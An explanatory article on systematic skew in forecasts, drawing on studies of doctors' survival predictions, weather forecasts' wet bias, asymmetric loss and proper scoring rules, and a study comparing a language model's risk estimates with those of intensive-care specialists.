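# Systematic skew in the forecasts AI systems give users in medicine and other high-stakes domains

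## What a skewed forecast is, and what doctors' forecasts show

People ask AI systems about illness, money and legal trouble, and many of their questions call for a forecast, which is a statement about an outcome the user does not yet know. A forecast can be a probability, a quantity such as months of survival, or a word such as "likely". Forecasts are skewed when their errors tend to go in one direction. Skew pushes every user towards the same mistake, whereas errors in both directions partly cancel out over many users. Skew is optimistic when it favours the better outcome for the user or patient, and pessimistic when it favours the worse one. Researchers have looked for skew in doctors' forecasts since at least 1972, and their work offers methods and warnings for studying it in AI systems.

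Suppose a woman's father has pancreatic cancer that has spread to his liver. She describes his condition to a chatbot and asks whether he will be alive in three months. Three things can go into the answer. The first is the system's estimate, the probability it would give if only accuracy counted, say 30%. The second is the report, the number or words she receives, such as "30%", "around 45%" or "he may well have longer than you fear". The third is the advice, such as to call a hospice this week or to wait for the next scan.

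Any one of these can be skewed while the others are not. A system may overestimate the father's chances and report that estimate unchanged. It may make a sound estimate of 30% but soften it to 45% when it tells the family. Or it may report 30% and still advise the family to put off the hospice call, as though he had plenty of time.

Advice needs its own standard, because good advice depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do as well as on probabilities. Someone with a 2% chance of a heart attack should probably go to hospital, since missing a heart attack is far worse than making an unnecessary trip (decision theorists call this an asymmetric loss). A system can recommend the trip without being pessimistic, as long as it doesn't inflate the risk by, for example, reporting the 2% as 20%. False reassurance is telling a user in danger that the risk is low, and false alarm is telling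 a safe user that the risk is high. A system can do either even when its estimate is good.

### One hundred patients

Suppose 100 patients, 50 frail and 50 stronger, ask the three-month question. Three months later, 10 of the frail patients and 30 of the stronger ones are alive. A forecaster who gave the frail group 20% and the stronger group 60% is calibrated, meaning the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Here are that forecaster and four others.

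| Forecaster | Stated chance, frail 50 | Stated chance, stronger 50 | Mean signed error | Unsigned calibration error | c-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 20% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Hopeful | 25% | 65% | +5 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Gloomy | 15% | 55% | −5 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Timid | 30% | 50% | 0 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Uniform | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The mean signed error is the average stated probability minus the observed frequency, in percentage points. Its sign gives the direction of the skew. A positive error means optimism here because the event is survival, but it would mean pessimism if the event were death. The unsigned calibration error is the average absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency after grouping patients by the probability they received, with each group weighted by its number of patients.

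The hopeful and the gloomy forecaster have the same unsigned error and the same Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for survival, 0 for death). Both score 0.2025, while the calibrated forecaster scores 0.2000. If a study publishes only these two measures, readers cannot tell whether the forecasts are too hopeful or too gloomy.

The last column measures discrimination, which is how well a forecaster ranks cases from low to high risk. The c-statistic is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had received a higher probability of survival than a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. Shifting every probability up or down by the same amount doesn't change the c-statistic.

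The mean signed error can also hide problems with a forecast. The timid forecaster is 10 points too hopeful about the frail and 10 points too gloomy about the strong, and these errors average to zero. The uniform forecaster tells everyone 40%, which is calibrated and unskewed but doesn't help anyone who wants to know which group they are in.

Psychologists use the word optimism in a narrower sense. The term "unrealistic optimism" comes from Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), in which 258 college students compared their own chances of 42 life events with those of their classmates. On the whole, the students rated their chances above average for good events and below average for bad ones. Because this design compares people with their peers without checking what happened to them, unbiased answers can produce the same pattern, as *Unrealistic optimism about future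 life events: A cautionary note* (2011) showed. For example, if 5 students in 100 carry nearly all the risk of a disease, the other 95 are right to rate their risk below average, and on a scale with a fixed top the 5 cannot rate theirs high enough to fully offset them. Optimism about one's own life also differs from optimism about someone else's, which is the kind a doctor or chatbot would show.

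### Where a language model's number comes from

These chatbots run on large language models, which developers train in stages. In pre-training, they repeatedly adjust a neural network's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text. The resulting network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. People then compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Many recent systems are also trained on problems with checkable solutions, and write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

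When a model writes "30%", it produces the number as it would any other word, as a likely continuation of the conversation. The number may reflect what medical text records about such patients, but also how doctors and health websites usually phrase forecasts, or what raters liked to read. Raters' preferences may well indicate whether the forecast was kind, but they are weak evidence of whether it was right, because raters normally had no way of knowing whether a given patient lived.

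A model can put the chance of survival at 40% in one conversation and the chance of death at 70% in another, because nothing in this process forces its answers to agree. *OptimismBench* (2026) uses such mismatches to measure directional bias in language models. Researchers also can't easily separate a model's estimate from the forecast it reports, because both come out as text. This is easier with doctors, because an investigator can ask them in private.

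### What doctors believe and what they would say

For *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) telephoned doctors who had just referred patients to one of five hospice programmes in Chicago and asked how long they expected each patient to live. The doctors gave their answers to the investigators, not the patients, so they had no need to comfort anyone. The analysis covers 343 doctors and 468 patients, whose median survival was 24 days.

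An estimate counted as accurate if actual survival fell between 0.67 and 1.33 times the prediction. 20% of the estimates were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% too pessimistic. Widening the range to between half and double the prediction changed the shares to 34%, 55% and 11%. On average, predicted survival was 5.3 times actual survival. The study left out 117 patients who had died before the investigators heard of them or reached the doctor. Including them would probably have raised the share of estimates that were too optimistic.

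The factor of 5.3 is the figure people remember, but it's the weakest evidence of skew among these figures, because an average of ratios runs high whenever some patients die very soon. If a doctor predicts 30 days for two patients, and one dies on day 10 and the other on day 50, the predictions are right on average. Yet the ratios of predicted to actual survival are 3 and 0.6, which average 1.8.

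The 63% to 17% split between optimistic and pessimistic estimates is stronger evidence of skew, though some of it could also arise without any bias. Suppose patients die at a constant daily rate and a doctor states the true average survival for such patients. A few long survivors pull that average up, so by the study's rule 49% of the doctor's estimates would count as optimistic, 26% as pessimistic and 25% as accurate. That accounts for part of the imbalance in Chicago but not all of it.

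The study's breakdown by actual survival can also mislead. Among the 251 patients who died within 30 days, predictions averaged about eight times actual survival. Among the 38 who lived more than 180 days, they averaged about 0.7 times, which is an underestimate. (The paper labels these figures as percentage overestimates, but they match its overall ratio of 5.3 only if read as predicted survival divided by actual.) Any forecaster with imperfect information will show this pattern, skewed or not, because sorting by outcome groups together patients who died unforeseeably early, and likewise those who lived unforeseeably long. Sorting by prediction is a sounder check, and the average ratio was then above 1 in every group, from 1.9 where doctors had predicted up to 30 days to almost 19 where they had predicted more than 180, although these too are averages of ratios.

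Few of the doctors' traits explained their errors. Roughly three quarters called themselves optimists, but this self-rating made no important difference to accuracy. The most experienced quarter made fewer errors in both directions. Doctors who had known the patient longer made more errors, and the paper reports that the odds of an overly pessimistic prediction rose 12% with each year of acquaintance. A commentary printed with the paper attributed the additional errors to attachment, which is an odd explanation for excess pessimism.

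In *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life*, Lamont and Christakis (2001) compared doctors' survival estimates with what those doctors would tell patients, using the cancer patients from the same hospices. They asked each doctor for a best estimate of survival and, about two minutes and 20 questions later, what the doctor would tell the patient if the patient or family insisted on a figure. In the 300 cases where doctors gave an estimate, they would have given the patient the same figure in 37%, a longer one in 28%, a shorter one in 12% and no figure in 23%.

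The doctors' median estimate of survival was 75 days, and the median figure intended for the patient was 90. The patients' median survival was 26 days. Most of the optimism was therefore in what the doctors believed, since their median estimate exceeded actual survival by 49 days and softening it for patients added another 15. Doctors stating average rather than median survival would not explain the gap, because their estimate was nearly three times the actual median, while under a constant death rate the average is only 1.4 times the median.

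The evidence that doctors soften their forecasts is thinner. The patient's request was hypothetical, and a doctor may have forgotten the first answer by the time the second question came. But forgetting should produce shorter figures about as often as longer ones, and the longer figures outnumbered the shorter by 85 to 36. Doctors also tended to lengthen the figure when their own estimate was short. Their private estimates averaged 81 days for patients who would have heard an inflated number, and 117 days for those who would have heard the frank one.

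Researchers differ on whether skewed forecasts change what happens to patients. Christakis and Lamont noted that doctors considered three months of hospice care ideal but patients typically got one, and suggested that doctors' optimism was part of the reason. Zhong and Lynn, in *Commentary (Zhong/Lynn): Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, doubted that better forecasts would change much. In SUPPORT, a large American study of seriously ill hospital patients, an effort to inform patients, families and doctors had made no difference, and where people died varied with the local supply of hospital beds.

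### How well the finding has held

The largest review since then, *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016), supports the direction of the error but leaves its size uncertain. It covers 42 studies with more than 12,000 estimates, which White and colleagues judged too varied to pool. Where clinicians had named a length of time, the review compared median predicted with median actual survival and found thirteen overestimates and five underestimates. Pooling the data anyway, as an earlier review had done, gives 44 days predicted against 25 actual, a factor of about two, though White and colleagues advise caution about even that figure.

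The evidence that doctors' forecasts are too optimistic is a little stronger than their count suggests. The largest of the five underestimates, 86 days, comes from a 2005 study of radiation oncologists in Toronto and looks like a sign error. A follow-up from the same clinic, *Are we better a decade later in the accuracy of survival prediction*, gives the 2005 result as an overestimate of 12.3 weeks, which is 86 days, and the review elsewhere describes those oncologists as overly optimistic. The other four underestimates range from 1 to 14 days. In the follow-up, which had 172 patients, the average overestimate had grown to 19 weeks.

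*Multidisciplinary clinical prediction of survival* (Shahzad, Baracos and colleagues, 2026) found a skew in the same direction in 2,776 predictions that staff at a Canadian cancer centre made between 2010 and 2014. Of these, 47% were too long and 22% too short. All eleven professional groups overestimated survival more often than they underestimated it. Palliative care physicians overshot by the least (a median of 47 days) and pharmacists by the most (161 days).

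The exceptions mostly involve patients further from death. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, eight oncologists predicted survival for 200 outpatients, who lived a median of 7.6 months. The oncologists were too pessimistic in 43.5% of cases and too optimistic in 23%. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) had oncologists state how long 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would live. These worst-case, expected and best-case figures were well calibrated in a group with a median survival of 12 months. A few studies with different scoring rules do not establish a trend, but applying the Chicago result to people who are ill and not yet dying would be risky.

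The form of the question seems to matter at least as much. SUPPORT asked doctors for the probability that a patient would survive two months and six months, not how long the patient would live. Zhong and Lynn examined the answers for 1,757 patients with advanced cancer and found that the average probability was virtually identical to the actual survival rate at both dates. They presented this as a direct challenge to the claim that doctors are systematically optimistic.

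In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, Stone, Chu and colleagues (2022) asked the same clinicians for both probabilities and categories of survival time for 1,833 patients with incurable cancer in England and Wales. Doctors gave an average probability of 58.2% for surviving 30 days, and 60.3% of the patients did. At 60 days the figures were 43.1% and 43.2%. By mean signed error, the probabilities were not optimistic, and at 30 days they were slightly pessimistic. But the doctor and nurse responsible for each patient also agreed on a category: "days", "weeks" or "months or more". By a count from the published table, the category was too long 503 times and too short 194 times.

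The same people's forecasts may be skewed in categories but not in probabilities partly because opposite errors cancel in the averages, as they do for the timid forecaster above. Stone and colleagues warn that little can be learned about individual patients from matching averages. Another part of the explanation may be that a single label leaves out the less likely outcome, which for many of these patients was an early death. For example, "weeks" is a reasonable label for a patient with a 40% chance of dying within two weeks, but if the patient does die in that time, the label counts as an optimistic error. The figures fit this explanation. Doctors' average probability of death by day 15 was about 27%, which corresponds to roughly 490 patients, while only 188 were given the agreed label "days".

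## How unequal costs of error bend a forecast

A forecaster who answers "how long does he have?" with a single figure has to choose it from a range of possible survival times, and the best choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the forecaster believes that a patient's survival follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 12 months and a standard deviation of 4. If overestimating survival hurts families more than underestimating it, the best figure to give is below 12. Such forecasts will be pessimistic on average when compared with actual survival, even though the belief behind them was sound.

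### The best single figure

The most familiar penalty for error is the squared error, (T − r)², where T is actual survival and r is the reported figure. Its expected value is the variance of T plus (mean of T − r)². Only the second term depends on r, and it is zero when r equals the mean, so the best figure to report is the mean, 12 months.

Now let the cost be linear, with a for every month by which the report falls short of actual survival and b for every month by which it overshoots. Let F(r) be the chance that the patient dies before r. Raising r slightly costs b per month if the patient dies before r, and saves a per month if the patient outlives it. The report is best where these two effects balance:

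b × F(r) = a × (1 − F(r)), so F(r) = a / (a + b)

The best report is therefore a quantile, the survival time that a fraction a/(a + b) of such patients fail to reach. With equal costs, this is the median. If overestimates cost three times as much as underestimates, it is the 25th percentile, which for a normal distribution lies 0.674 standard deviations below the mean, at 12 − 0.674 × 4 = 9.3 months. If each month of underestimate has a cost of 1, reporting 9.3 instead of 12 lowers the expected cost from 6.4 to 5.1. However, three in four patients then outlive the forecast, which is on average 2.7 months too short.

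Linear costs treat the twelfth month of error like the first. Economists often use a cost called linex (short for linear-exponential), which grows faster in one direction. For an overestimate of x = r − T months, with negative x meaning an underestimate, the cost is e^(cx) − cx − 1. When c is positive, large overestimates cost exponentially more and large underestimates only about linearly more. With c = 0.25, being four months too hopeful costs about twice as much as being four months too gloomy, and at eight months the ratio is nearly four. Setting the derivative of the expected cost to zero gives r = −(1/c) × ln E[e^(−cT)], where E means the expected value. For a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this simplifies to

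r = μ − cσ²/2

which is 10 months in the example.

The table gives the best report, in months, for three beliefs that all have a mean of 12. The last column assumes that patients die at a constant rate, so a few live much longer than the rest.

| Cost of error | Normal, SD 2 | Normal, SD 4 | Constant death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (mean) | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Linear, equal costs (median) | 12.0 | 12.0 | 8.3 |
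| Linear, overestimates cost three times as much | 10.7 | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| Linear, underestimates cost three times as much | 13.3 | 14.7 | 16.6 |
| Linex, c = 0.25 | 11.5 | 10.0 | 5.5 |

Two forecasters can agree on the probability distribution of a patient's survival time, weigh overestimates and underestimates equally, and still give estimates almost four months apart because one reports the mean and the other the median. So a question such as "how long will he live?" has no single right answer until someone specifies which summary of the distribution they want.

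The table also shows that shading grows with uncertainty. For normal beliefs, doubling the standard deviation doubles the shading under linear loss and quadruples it under linex loss. A forecaster who knew the date of death would not shade at all. Pessimism, by contrast, could make forecasts wrong by the same amount for every patient, so whether the skew grows with uncertainty is a clue to its cause.

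### When the answer is yes or no

Many medical questions ask whether to act. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, c_FP the cost of acting when it isn't (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of waiting when it is (a false negative). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and waiting has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Acting is better when p exceeds the action threshold:

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

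If missing an emergency is 10 times as bad as a needless trip to hospital, the threshold for advising the trip is a 1/11 (0.091) chance of an emergency. By the same formula, advising someone with a 2% chance of a heart attack to go to hospital makes sense only if missing the attack is at least 49 times as bad as a needless trip, a ratio many people would accept.

Doctors can usually order a test as well. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived two thresholds for this case. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

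A simplified example shows how far apart the two thresholds can be. Suppose the costs are still 1 and 10, and a test that costs 0.05 detects 90% of real cases and correctly clears 80% of healthy people. Testing then has a lower expected cost than doing nothing when the risk is above 2.7%, and a lower expected cost than treating at once when the risk is below 42%. "Get this checked" is therefore reasonable advice at risks well below the 9.1% at which treatment would be worthwhile if no test existed.

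### Keeping costs out of the probability

The costs of error belong in the user's threshold for acting, and a system that also builds them into the probability counts them twice. Suppose a user has a 5% risk of a condition, and missing it would be 10 times as bad as a false alarm. His threshold for going to hospital is 9.1%, so he should wait. A system that tries to allow for the same costs might multiply the odds (the chance he has the condition divided by the chance he doesn't) by ten and report 34%. That is above his threshold, so he goes to hospital. With forecasts adjusted this way, he would go at any true risk above about 1%, as though a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

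Shading a probability also causes problems when an error would have different consequences for different people. Suppose a system accurately estimates a 30% chance that a father will live three more months. His daughter can use that figure to decide whether to call a hospice, and his son can use it to decide whether to fly home tonight. If the system raises the figure to 45% to spare the daughter's feelings, the son may book his flight too late.

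A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. The Brier score from the previous section is one. If a forecaster believes p and reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Lower scores are better, and the second term is zero only when q = p. A forecaster who believes 30% but reports 45% raises their expected score from 0.21 to 0.2325.

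Some reasonable-looking scores reward forecasters for reporting something other than what they believe. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believes an event has a 30% chance does best to report 0%. Developers might also multiply the Brier penalty by ten whenever the event happens, because misses are ten times as bad as false alarms. The best report for a believed probability p is then 10p/(10p + 1 − p), so a believed 2% becomes 17% and a believed 5% becomes 34%. Developers who trained or selected a system with this score would be rewarding it for overstating risks.

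The Brier score is directly related to the thresholds at which users act. Suppose many users have thresholds t spread evenly between 0 and 1, with each user's costs scaled so that c_FP = t and c_FN = 1 − t. If the true probability is p and the system reports q, only users with thresholds between p and q make the wrong choice, and each loses |t − p| in expectation. Adding up these losses gives (q − p)²/2, which is half the Brier penalty for misreporting and is zero only when the system reports the true probability.

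A score can reflect unequal costs of error and remain proper by giving some probability thresholds more weight than others. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, built such a score with extra weight on low thresholds. If that weight is large enough, the score penalizes understating a risk by some factor more than overstating it by the same factor, yet the true probability still scores best. They used it to compare methods for estimating how often small language models would produce a particular output whose probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. When the penalties were roughly equal, their own method beat the strongest rival on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the rival could win because it tended to overestimate. So even under a proper score, the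 ranking of two inaccurate forecasters can depend on how harmful each kind of error is assumed to be.

### The wet bias

Weather forecasts are the best-known example of probabilities that seem adjusted to suit an audience. People caught in unexpected rain complain more than people who carried an umbrella for nothing, so a commercial forecaster has a reason to overstate the chance of rain. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 169,163 of the American broadcaster's forecasts with precipitation records from 42 locations between November 2004 and January 2006.

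The same-day forecasts gave an average 23.2% chance of precipitation, but it fell in 18.0% of cases, a mean signed error of +5.2 percentage points. From April to September the error was +8.6 points. When the forecast was 20%, precipitation fell only 5.5% of the time. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, so the skew came mostly from low probabilities.

The study provides much stronger evidence of the skew than of a motive for it. Bickel and Kim suggested that the forecasters' editing software might be responsible. Forecasters changed probabilities indirectly by editing a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then made the smallest adjustment to the probabilities that fitted the new words. The program counted anything up to 29% as dry and apparently treated all dry probabilities as nearly equivalent.

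The pattern of errors rules out the possibility that broadcasters raised the odds of rain by the same factor in every forecast. Turning 5.5% into 20% multiplies the odds by about 4.3. A forecaster who always applied that factor would say 50% when the real chance was 19%, but forecasts of 50% were about right. Broadcasters who worried only about rain on days when the forecast sounded dry might have inflated just the low numbers, but the software might have done the same. Forecasts and rainfall records can't show which explanation is right.

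The bias also changed over time. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined almost 13 million forecasts for 734 American weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010. The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts were still 3.2 points too wet from October to March but only 0.6 points too wet from April to September. Averaged over all lead times covered, its forecasts were about one point too dry. The follow-up left out same-day forecasts, so it doesn't show whether the largest near-term errors had disappeared.

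The public National Weather Service understated the chance of precipitation by 3.2 percentage points in the cooler months and 4.5 in the warmer ones. At least some of this probably comes from how Bickel and colleagues read the service's website. The site didn't display 0% and seldom displayed 10%, and they counted a missing number as 0%.

### Wrong belief or unequal costs

In the earlier example, patients live 12 months on average. One forecaster wrongly believes the average is 9.3 months and reports that. Another correctly believes it is 12 but reports 9.3 because an overestimate is three times as bad as an underestimate of the same size. If the spread of survival is the same for all patients, the two forecasters make the same errors, so no statistical analysis of those errors can tell them apart.

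Economists ran into this identification problem when they tested whether professional forecasters were rational. The usual tests check whether errors average zero and whether the forecaster could have predicted them from information already available. These tests are appropriate if the forecaster wants to minimise squared error. But Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, showed that the tests become unreliable if errors in one direction matter even slightly more to the forecaster than errors in the other. A forecaster who fails a test may be irrational, or may have good reason to fear one kind of error more. Aretz, Bartram and Pope (2011), in *Asymmetric loss functions and the rationality of expected stock returns*, pointed out that earlier studies that rejected the rationality of forecasts of the S&P 500, an American share index, had also assumed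 that errors of equal size mattered equally in both directions.

In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005), Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer assumed that the forecaster is rational and asked which costs would make the observed errors the best available. The analyst chooses a family of costs, for example *a* times the size of the error raised to the power *k* for underestimates, and *b* times the same quantity for overestimates, then fixes *k* and estimates the ratio of *a* to *b*.

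When k = 1, the share of overestimates gives the cost ratio, because a rational forecaster overestimates in a share a/(a + b) of cases. This is the quantile result applied in reverse. When k = 2, the share of the total absolute error that comes from overestimates gives the ratio instead.

This explanation easily fits the estimates of the hospice doctors in Chicago, but the fit proves little. Adding half of their accurate estimates to the 63% that were too optimistic gives 73% overestimates. With k = 1, the doctors therefore behaved as if underestimating survival by a month were 2.7 times as bad as overestimating it by a month. On that reading, they knew how long their patients had and preferred not to give up on anyone too early. But the calculation would also give 2.7 if they had simply been mistaken, because some ratio can always be found to fit a single share of overestimates.

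The choice of k also affects what an analyst infers about a forecaster's preferences. If the death rate is constant, a doctor who reports the true average survival overestimates it for 63% of patients. An analyst who assumes k = 1 would wrongly conclude that this doctor considers underestimates 1.7 times as bad as overestimates. Assuming k = 2 would correctly show that the doctor considers them equally bad.

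Testing whether unequal costs explain a forecaster's skew requires more facts than unknowns. Elliott and colleagues get the extra facts from information the forecaster had at the time. A rational forecaster with fixed linear costs should overshoot equally often in every group of patients that the forecaster could tell apart. If a doctor overshoots for 60% of patients with one cancer and 85% of those with another, no single cost ratio explains both, and the analyst can reject the combined assumption of rational belief and fixed linear costs. The Chicago data are weak evidence of such a failure, because the average ratio of predicted to actual survival rose steeply with the length of the prediction, whereas a constant shading factor would tend to keep it level.

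The method assumes that the true costs belong to the chosen family, that they stay the same across cases or change only in ways the analyst has modelled, and that the forecaster uses the available information correctly. The last assumption is what is in dispute when someone asks whether a doctor or a chatbot is biased. If the test rejects the assumptions, at least one of them is false, but the test doesn't show which. If it doesn't reject them, unequal costs could explain the forecasts, but so could a wrong belief that produces the same pattern.

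Patton and Timmermann's tests work when the analyst doesn't know how the forecaster weighs different errors, but they require assumptions about how the outcomes arise. For example, if patients' survival distributions differ only in their average, a forecaster who weighs errors only by size and direction should report the same quantile every time, whatever the weights are, so the share of overestimates should be the same in every group. This check is useful where the assumption is plausible, but survival times usually differ in spread and shape as well.

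Evidence beyond the errors themselves is better for detecting shading. Lamont and Christakis asked doctors for their own estimate and for what they would tell the patient, which measured some of the shading directly. An experimenter can also change the costs while holding the evidence fixed, as researchers have done with language models by rewriting the prompt. A forecaster's belief about the patient should not change when only the costs change. Asking for a probability also helps, because the probability a calibrated forecaster should report doesn't depend on the costs, while the best single survival time does.

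### Proper scores can favour one kind of error

Even proper scores penalize some errors less than others. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) proved this in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* for forecasts that give a whole distribution, such as the chance of dying by each future date. They studied several scores, including two widely used ones. The logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast assigned to what happened. The continuous ranked probability (CRP) loss squares the difference between the forecast chance of death by each date and the outcome (1 if the patient had died by then, 0 if not), then adds up the squares over all dates.

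For a normal distribution with the right centre, the logarithmic loss penalises a forecast with half the true spread more than one with double the true spread. The continuous ranked probability (CRP) loss penalises the doubled spread more. Nearly all the scores studied give equal penalties to forecasts centred too high or too low by the same amount, and the logarithmic loss does too if the distribution is symmetric.

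When the death rate is constant, one number fixes both the average survival time and its spread, so a forecast that gets the spread wrong is also too optimistic or too pessimistic. Suppose the true average is 12 months and a hospital must choose between a model that predicts 24 and one that predicts 6. For this distribution, the CRP loss adds a penalty of 2 for the hopeful model and 1 for the gloomy one, while the logarithmic loss adds 0.19 and 0.31. The hospital would therefore choose the gloomy model under the CRP loss and the hopeful model under the logarithmic loss, even though both are proper scores.

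Buchweitz and colleagues found similar effects in real forecasts when they rescored weekly predictions of Covid-19 deaths in American states from April 2020 to March 2023. Among ten leading forecasting teams, the four with the widest distributions ranked an average of two places higher under the logarithmic loss than under the CRP loss, while the four with the narrowest ranked an average of 1.75 places higher under the CRP loss. The logarithmic loss also penalised forecasts shifted towards fewer deaths less than forecasts shifted equally far towards more deaths, which the researchers attribute to the forecasts' long upper tails. Choosing forecasts by logarithmic loss in that setting could therefore favour optimistic ones.

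These asymmetries also give forecasters a reason to hedge when the population may have changed. Suppose past patients lived 12 months on average, and the forecaster suspects that patients at a new hospital will average either 6 or 24 months, with equal probability. The forecaster must report a distribution with a constant death rate. The best average to report is 15 months under the logarithmic loss, 13.6 under the CRP loss and 10.6 under the quadratic loss, which is related to the Brier score but applies to continuous outcomes. Each of these averages has a lower expected loss, under its own loss function, than the 12 months based on the old data.

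Calling this hedging slightly overstates the critics' case against proper scores. A forecaster who expects 6 or 24 months with equal probability no longer expects 12, and the 15 months favoured by the logarithmic loss is the average of the two. If the forecaster could report the full mixture of both possibilities, that mixture would have the best expected score under every proper rule. The answers differ because the forecaster has to report a distribution too simple to represent the mixture, and each score penalises the mismatch differently.

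## Forecasts checked against what happened to patients

Suppose a hospital asks a chatbot to estimate the risk of death for each of 200 patients. The estimates average 20%, which implies 40 deaths, but 50 patients (25%) die. The mean signed error is 20 − 25 = −5 percentage points. The negative sign means the forecasts were too optimistic on average, because they underestimated the risk of death.

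Medical statisticians often express the same gap as the ratio of observed to expected events, here 50/40 = 1.25. A ratio above 1 means the event happened more often than forecast, so the forecasts were too optimistic if the event is death and too pessimistic if it is recovery.

A gap of this size can also arise by chance. If every patient had a 25% risk, the share who died would vary between groups of 200 with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200), or about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −11 to +1 points for the signed error and from 0.98 to 1.59 for the ratio. These intervals include 0 and 1 respectively, the values for no error, so the 5-point optimism is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

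Larger samples can settle the question. In *PREDICT version 3.1 overestimates survival in older women with breast cancer*, researchers compared a conventional statistical tool's forecasts with the women's actual survival. The tool predicted an average five-year survival of 81.6%, but only 74.4% of the women survived that long, an overestimate of 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 6.3 to 8.0). The observed-to-expected ratio was 1.39 for deaths but would be 0.91 for survival, which makes the same error look much smaller. The error also varied widely between patients. It was 0.9 points for women with no other illnesses and 34.2 points for those with five or more.

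Two further measures come from a regression of outcomes on forecasts. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

actual log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

A calibrated forecaster has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. Analysts often estimate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1, so that it measures only the overall shift. If all 200 patients in the example had received a forecast of 20%, the intercept would be +0.29, meaning that the actual odds of death were 1.33 times the forecast odds.

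Forecasts are too close together when the slope is above 1 and too extreme when it is below 1. The timid forecaster in the first section, whose opposite errors cancelled out, has a slope of 2.1. In *Beyond Sarcopenia*, a study of recovery after Covid-19, two conventional models ranked patients about equally well, but one had a slope of 0.486. With an intercept of zero, that slope means that the outcome happens to 74% of patients given a 90% forecast and 26% of those given a 10% forecast.

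None of these faults shows up in the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the same as the c-statistic for yes-or-no outcomes. The ROC curve plots sensitivity (the share of patients with the event whom the forecaster flags) against the share of patients without the event whom it flags, at each flagging threshold. Suppose the hospital halves every forecast for its 200 patients. A 15% threshold now flags the same patients that a 30% threshold flagged before, so the curve and its area stay the same. But the forecasts now imply only 20 deaths, and the observed-to-expected ratio doubles to 2.5.

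Researchers still rely heavily on ranking measures. According to *CURA* (2026), the vast majority of studies that use clinical language models to predict risk pay little attention to calibration. This habit predates language models. *Risk prediction models for venous thromboembolism in stroke*, a review of seven studies of conventional models, found that none reported a calibration slope or intercept.

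### Risk forecasts for hospital patients

The most detailed comparison between a language model and doctors concerns delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood supply to part of the brain that can occur several days after an aneurysm bursts. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) used the records of 216 patients at a Turkish hospital. They gave ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Thinking) each patient's data from day 1, then from days 1 and 3, then from days 1, 3 and 5, each time in a new chat, and asked it to rate the risk as a percentage and as low, moderate or high. Two intensive-care specialists judged the same data without knowing the outcomes. An independent panel reached a firm diagnosis for 201 patients, of whom 60 had the complication.

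The model ranked patients about as well as the specialists did, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.75 against 0.71 to 0.76. Its calibration intercepts were −0.04, −0.24 and −0.35 at the three stages, so it overstated the risk more at each stage. Only the last intercept differed clearly from zero (95% confidence interval −0.68 to −0.02). Because the slope at that stage was almost exactly 1, this intercept means that a stated 40% corresponded to an actual risk of about 32%, with a plausible range of 25% to 40%.

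A different choice of patients could make the overstatement larger or smaller. By day 5, 16 of the 60 patients already had documented signs of the complication. Leaving them out would make the overstatement larger, because it would remove 16 events but no patients who stayed free of the complication. The calibration analysis also excluded 15 very sick patients whose diagnosis the panel couldn't settle. If all of them had the complication, including them would make the overstatement smaller.

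The model's labels were also more cautious than the specialists'. It gave false reassurance, meaning a "low" label for a patient who developed the complication, in 12% of cases (7 of 60) on day 1 and 3% (2 of 60) by day 5. The rates were 12% to 15% for one specialist and 17% to 23% for the other. But the model also labelled about 70% of the evaluations of unaffected patients as moderate or high risk, compared with about 47% for the specialists. Ay and colleagues attribute the lower rate of false reassurance to this caution, since the model was no better than the specialists at distinguishing patients who would develop the complication from those who wouldn't. They couldn't properly compare the model's calibration with the specialists' because the specialists had chosen from four broad ranges of probability.

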